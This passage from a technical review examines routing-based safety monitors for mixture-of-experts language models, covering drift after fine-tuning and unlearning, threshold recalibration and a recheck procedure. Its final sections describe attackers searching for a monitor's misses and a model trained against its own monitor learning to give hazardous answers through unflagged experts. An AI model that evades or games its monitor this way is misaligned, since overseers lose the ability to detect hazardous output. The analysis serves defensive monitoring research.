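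In most of these experiments, the router's weights did not change. Kim and colleagues trained only small additions to the attention layers, equal to 0.015% of the parameters in OLMoE. The routing drifted because the hidden states entering the router had changed.

### Holding the routing in place

Their defence, SafeMoE (unrelated to the model of the same name built by Hashemzadeh and colleagues), turns drift into a training penalty. It stores the original router's probabilities for 100 harmful instructions. By default, once per pass through the fine-tuning data, it trains the model to reproduce them. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers:

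| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |

The attack on the last two models was stronger, using 500 examples that were all harmful. The defence added about 2% to OLMoE's training time and lowered its score on summaries from 49.3 to 48.9. It worked less well when OLMoE was learning to write database queries, and 17% of answers remained unsafe.

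This is better evidence than the correlation, because unsafe answers became rarer when Kim and colleagues penalized the drift in routing. But the penalty also pulls the hidden states for harmful requests back towards their original values, and that alone might restore the refusals. Kim and colleagues did not test whether a routing detector kept working. The penalty applies only to the last token of general harmful instructions, so it may not prevent drift in the routing of virology text.

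### How much different kinds of training change

Much of a router's behaviour is fixed early in pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues (2024) compared the experts OLMoE's routers selected at intermediate stages of pretraining with those they selected at the end. After 1% of pretraining, up to about 60% of the selections matched the final ones, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. After 40%, up to about 80% matched.

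Neurons inside an expert can change in importance even when the ranking of the whole expert is more stable. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance at successive training stages in three open model families. Between neighbouring stages of pretraining, the median correlations of the neuron rankings ranged from 0.842 to 0.939, while the rankings of whole experts were more stable. The neuron rankings changed less during post-training, the later phase that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, with correlations of 0.997 to 0.998.

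Post-training can change individual expert selections far more than it changed Zhou and colleagues' rankings. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, fine-tuned Moonlight-16B-A3B, which selects 6 of 64 experts, on 20,000 coding examples. On new text of the same kind, the model kept only 48% of its original selections, or about three experts out of six. Zhou and colleagues' rankings average over many tokens, so they can remain stable while single tokens change experts. Lee and colleagues measured drift on coding, the subject of the training, and a biology monitor would need the same measurement on biology.

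Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, also changes routing. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly 10% of the experts selected for the same response differed after each update of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. We can't add these changes up over a training run, because later updates may reverse earlier ones. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) compares the final models instead. On mathematics questions, every training method it tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B concentrated routing on fewer experts, and reinforcement learning did so most.

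Expert selections can differ even without further training. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the selections made by two software engines running the same model, which has 24 MoE layers and selects four experts in each. The engines selected different sets of experts in an average of 3.69 layers per token, and the same sets in every layer for only 8.0% of tokens. If the sets differed by one expert each time, about 4% of all selections differed. An operator who changes the software and the model at the same time could mistake this noise for drift.

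### Unlearning by rerouting

Unlearning can change the routing because it trains the model to fail at hazardous questions, and sending those questions to experts that know less achieves this without erasing any knowledge. *SEUF* (2024) described this shortcut early on. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured it with four unlearning methods on WMDP's cyber questions in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

They compared expert selections before and after unlearning on text about knowledge the model was supposed to retain. The overlap (shared experts divided by distinct ones) was 0.21 to 0.45, or about three to five shared experts out of eight. Even harmless text, which a monitor must not flag, was therefore routed very differently after unlearning. Zhu and colleagues observed larger training gradients for the router than for the experts, probably because one small matrix controls access to all the experts.

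Zhu and colleagues tested whether the hazardous knowledge had survived unlearning by forcing the model to use its old experts on questions whose routing had shifted. Accuracy rose from 26%, close to guessing, to 37%, so some of the knowledge was still in the bypassed experts. Changing only the form of the prompt recovered about as much, which means the model could also reach the knowledge by another route. A detector trained on the old routing could miss answers produced that way, though they did not test a detector.

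*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) considers freezing the router as a remedy in reinforcement learning, but in the unlearning experiment the overlap was still only 0.57 with a frozen router. *SEUF* explains that training changes the experts in one layer, and their output becomes the next router's input.

GRIP does better by restricting the router's updates so that retained text keeps its experts. The overlap in expert selection was at least 0.94, and forcing the model to use the old experts raised accuracy only from 24% to 27%. GRIP made training take 1.71 times as long, or 1.21 times with a faster version that corrects the router afterwards. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) adds that changing a single expert is not enough when several hold the knowledge.

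### A broken detector and a changed model

Routing can change enough to break a detector while the model behaves as before. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a constructed case. If two experts give identical outputs for a token, the router can replace one with the other without changing the model's predictions. A detector that counted uses of the first expert would lose that part of its signal.

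The model can also change in ways that the amount of drift doesn't reveal, so stable routing doesn't prove that it still behaves as it did. Lee and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the router close to its original state while it learned from the coding examples. Both kept 48% or 49% of selections, as ordinary fine-tuning did, but the models' average score on nine benchmarks was about 39.5, compared with 33.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. Another fine-tuning method, in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026), left the router's probabilities almost unchanged but altered the experts' outputs more than the other methods tested.

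A model that stops refusing hazardous questions may still route them much as before, so a detector of hazardous subjects could keep its full accuracy. But each question the detector missed would be more dangerous, because the model would now answer it.

Even if the detector still ranks texts correctly, its alarm threshold may no longer suit the new model. Suppose its scores for harmless texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for hazardous texts have mean 3 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms. If further training moves all scores by the same amount, the AUROC stays at 0.98, but the alarms change:

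| Shift in all scores | False alarms | Hazardous texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% |

An operator who checked only the AUROC would notice nothing in either case.

### What happened to hidden-state probes

Probes on hidden states offer a comparison for how well a detector can work after a model is updated. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four dense models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was trained on a stronger model's reasoning, and the other was the developer's chat model.

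The direction in the hidden state that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts like those used for training, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set.

Geometry explains why such a large rotation does so little damage. If the two kinds of prompt form round clouds of equal spread, and rotation by an angle $\theta$ is the only change, the probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the distance between them. For 30 degrees that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to 0.90. The probes on the reasoning models kept more, between 88% and 98% of the separation.

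The alarms were less reliable. On the original models, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the reasoning models, the same probes at the same threshold wrongly flagged 38% to 68% of the harmful-sounding prompts. Resetting the threshold on one collection of prompts didn't make the alarms reliable on another. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the training collection caught only 19% to 34% in the independent set.

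These results may not carry over to routing, where a small change in the hidden state can change which expert is chosen if the router scores are nearly tied. RouteScan doesn't show whether they carry over, because Lv and colleagues trained a separate detector for each model they tested.

### Rechecking after an update

Comparing the old and new models on fixed texts takes six steps.

1. Before the update, set aside reference texts that played no part in training the detector. They should include hazardous passages, harmless passages on the same topics with the same vocabulary, and several thousand ordinary requests. Fix the answers as well as the prompts, so that both models process identical tokens.
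2. Run the old model twice, including once on any new software or hardware. The difference between the runs is the noise level.
3. Run the new model and calculate the selection overlap for each layer and each kind of text. With $T$ tokens and $k$ experts selected, it is
$$O=\frac{1}{Tk}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|S_t^{\text{old}}\cap S_t^{\text{new}}\right| ,$$
where $S_t$ is the set selected for token $t$. Two unrelated selections from $N$ experts would give $k/N$ on average.
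4. Apply the old detector without changes and calculate its AUROC, comparing hazardous passages with the harmless ones on the same topics.
5. Keep the old threshold and count false alarms and detections, with separate false-alarm rates for ordinary requests and for harmless texts that sound hazardous.
6. Test the model's behaviour separately, including its WMDP score and how often it refuses. Then let it write its own answers and repeat steps 4 and 5 on those, because its writing may have changed too.

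A detector that uses only expert counts needs one more number in step 3. Jin, Wang and colleagues calculate each expert's share of a response's selections in the old and new routing, add up the absolute differences and halve the sum. If the shares in a three-expert layer go from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the result is 0.1. This number can be zero even when every token has changed experts, if the changes cancel out. In that case a count-based detector would give the same scores as before, while one that uses paths might fail.

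The AUROC and the false alarms matter more than the overlap when deciding what to do:

| Old detector's AUROC | False alarms at the old threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | Keep the detector |
| Similar | Changed | Set a new threshold on the new model |
| Much lower | Any | Train a new detector on the new model's routing |

If a new detector also fails, the router may no longer separate the two kinds of text. If it succeeds, the routing still contains the information and only the pattern has changed.

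Small samples can hide a problem. With 200 texts of each kind and an AUROC near 0.9, the standard error is about 0.016, so a fall of 0.02 may be due to chance. Reliably detecting a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% can take about 2,300 harmless texts. Designated experts like those REX creates need the same checks, because their router can drift too.

### When someone targets the monitor

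So far nobody has been trying to fool the detector. In their introduction, Lv and colleagues cite studies suggesting that attackers can manipulate expert routing to weaken a model's safety training.

RouteScan's good results on jailbreaks show how often it catches people who aren't trying to avoid it, not how well it resists such an attacker. Lv and colleagues assume that malicious users can write prompts and read replies but can't see the expert loads. Their test prompts came from existing jailbreak methods, which aim to get past the model's refusals and don't favour prompts that make the routing look harmless.

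An attacker can search for a monitor's misses and reuse them, even if they are rare enough to barely affect its average score in a normal test. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of jailbreaks in a known style. An attacker who makes 100 attempts and learns which ones went unnoticed has an 87% chance of finding at least one miss, if the misses are independent. Using the results of earlier attempts to adjust later ones would improve the odds. A monitor that blocks a request immediately shows the attacker that it was detected, while one that silently records it for later review reveals much less but can't stop the answer.

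Estimates of how much room there is for evasion rest partly on inference. At each layer, most of the hidden state (the router-blind part) has no effect on that layer's routing, and different sets of experts may support the same dangerous answer. But the model still has to be able to process the request correctly, and making hundreds of expert counts misleading at once is probably harder than avoiding one suspicious expert.

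To measure how well the monitor resists evasion, an operator would need a team that knows how it works and tries to defeat it in a controlled setting. The team should count an attempt as a success only if the monitor misses it and the model still gives the hazardous help. The team should also report how many attempts it made, because the success rate is hard to interpret without that number.

### Training a model against its own monitor

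A developer might also penalize the model during training whenever the monitor raises an alarm, hoping to make the model safer. The model can reduce that penalty by no longer giving hazardous answers, or by giving the same answers through experts that the monitor doesn't associate with hazards. If the second change is easier to learn, training may produce it even if the model has no intention to deceive.

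That prediction is an inference, but the unlearning experiments are a close parallel. Zhu and colleagues' models got hazardous questions wrong partly because the router had moved away from experts that still held the knowledge. Training against a routing monitor would reward this rerouting directly. Lee and colleagues found a related problem when they forced the router to follow its original preferences during training. This preserved the usual groupings of experts at least as well as gentler methods did, but performance fell sharply. They warn that a measure of distance from the original model stops being informative when training optimizes it directly.

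Kim and colleagues' defence shows that training on a routing measure can still be useful. They used a separate model to read the answers and show that the defence worked, which the drift score alone could not have shown. The defence also made the router favour the experts it already preferred for harmful requests even more strongly. A detector would therefore need rechecking after this kind of training too.

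A developer who wants to keep a monitor informative should leave its scores out of the training penalty. The developer should also use other tests to choose between versions of a model, because picking the one that sets off the monitor least often also favors evasion, though more weakly. If the monitor has already influenced training, the developer can collect new hazardous answers from the model and train one probe on its hidden states and another on its routing. If only the hidden-state probe still detects the hazard, the model is still producing hazardous material but its routing no longer reveals it.
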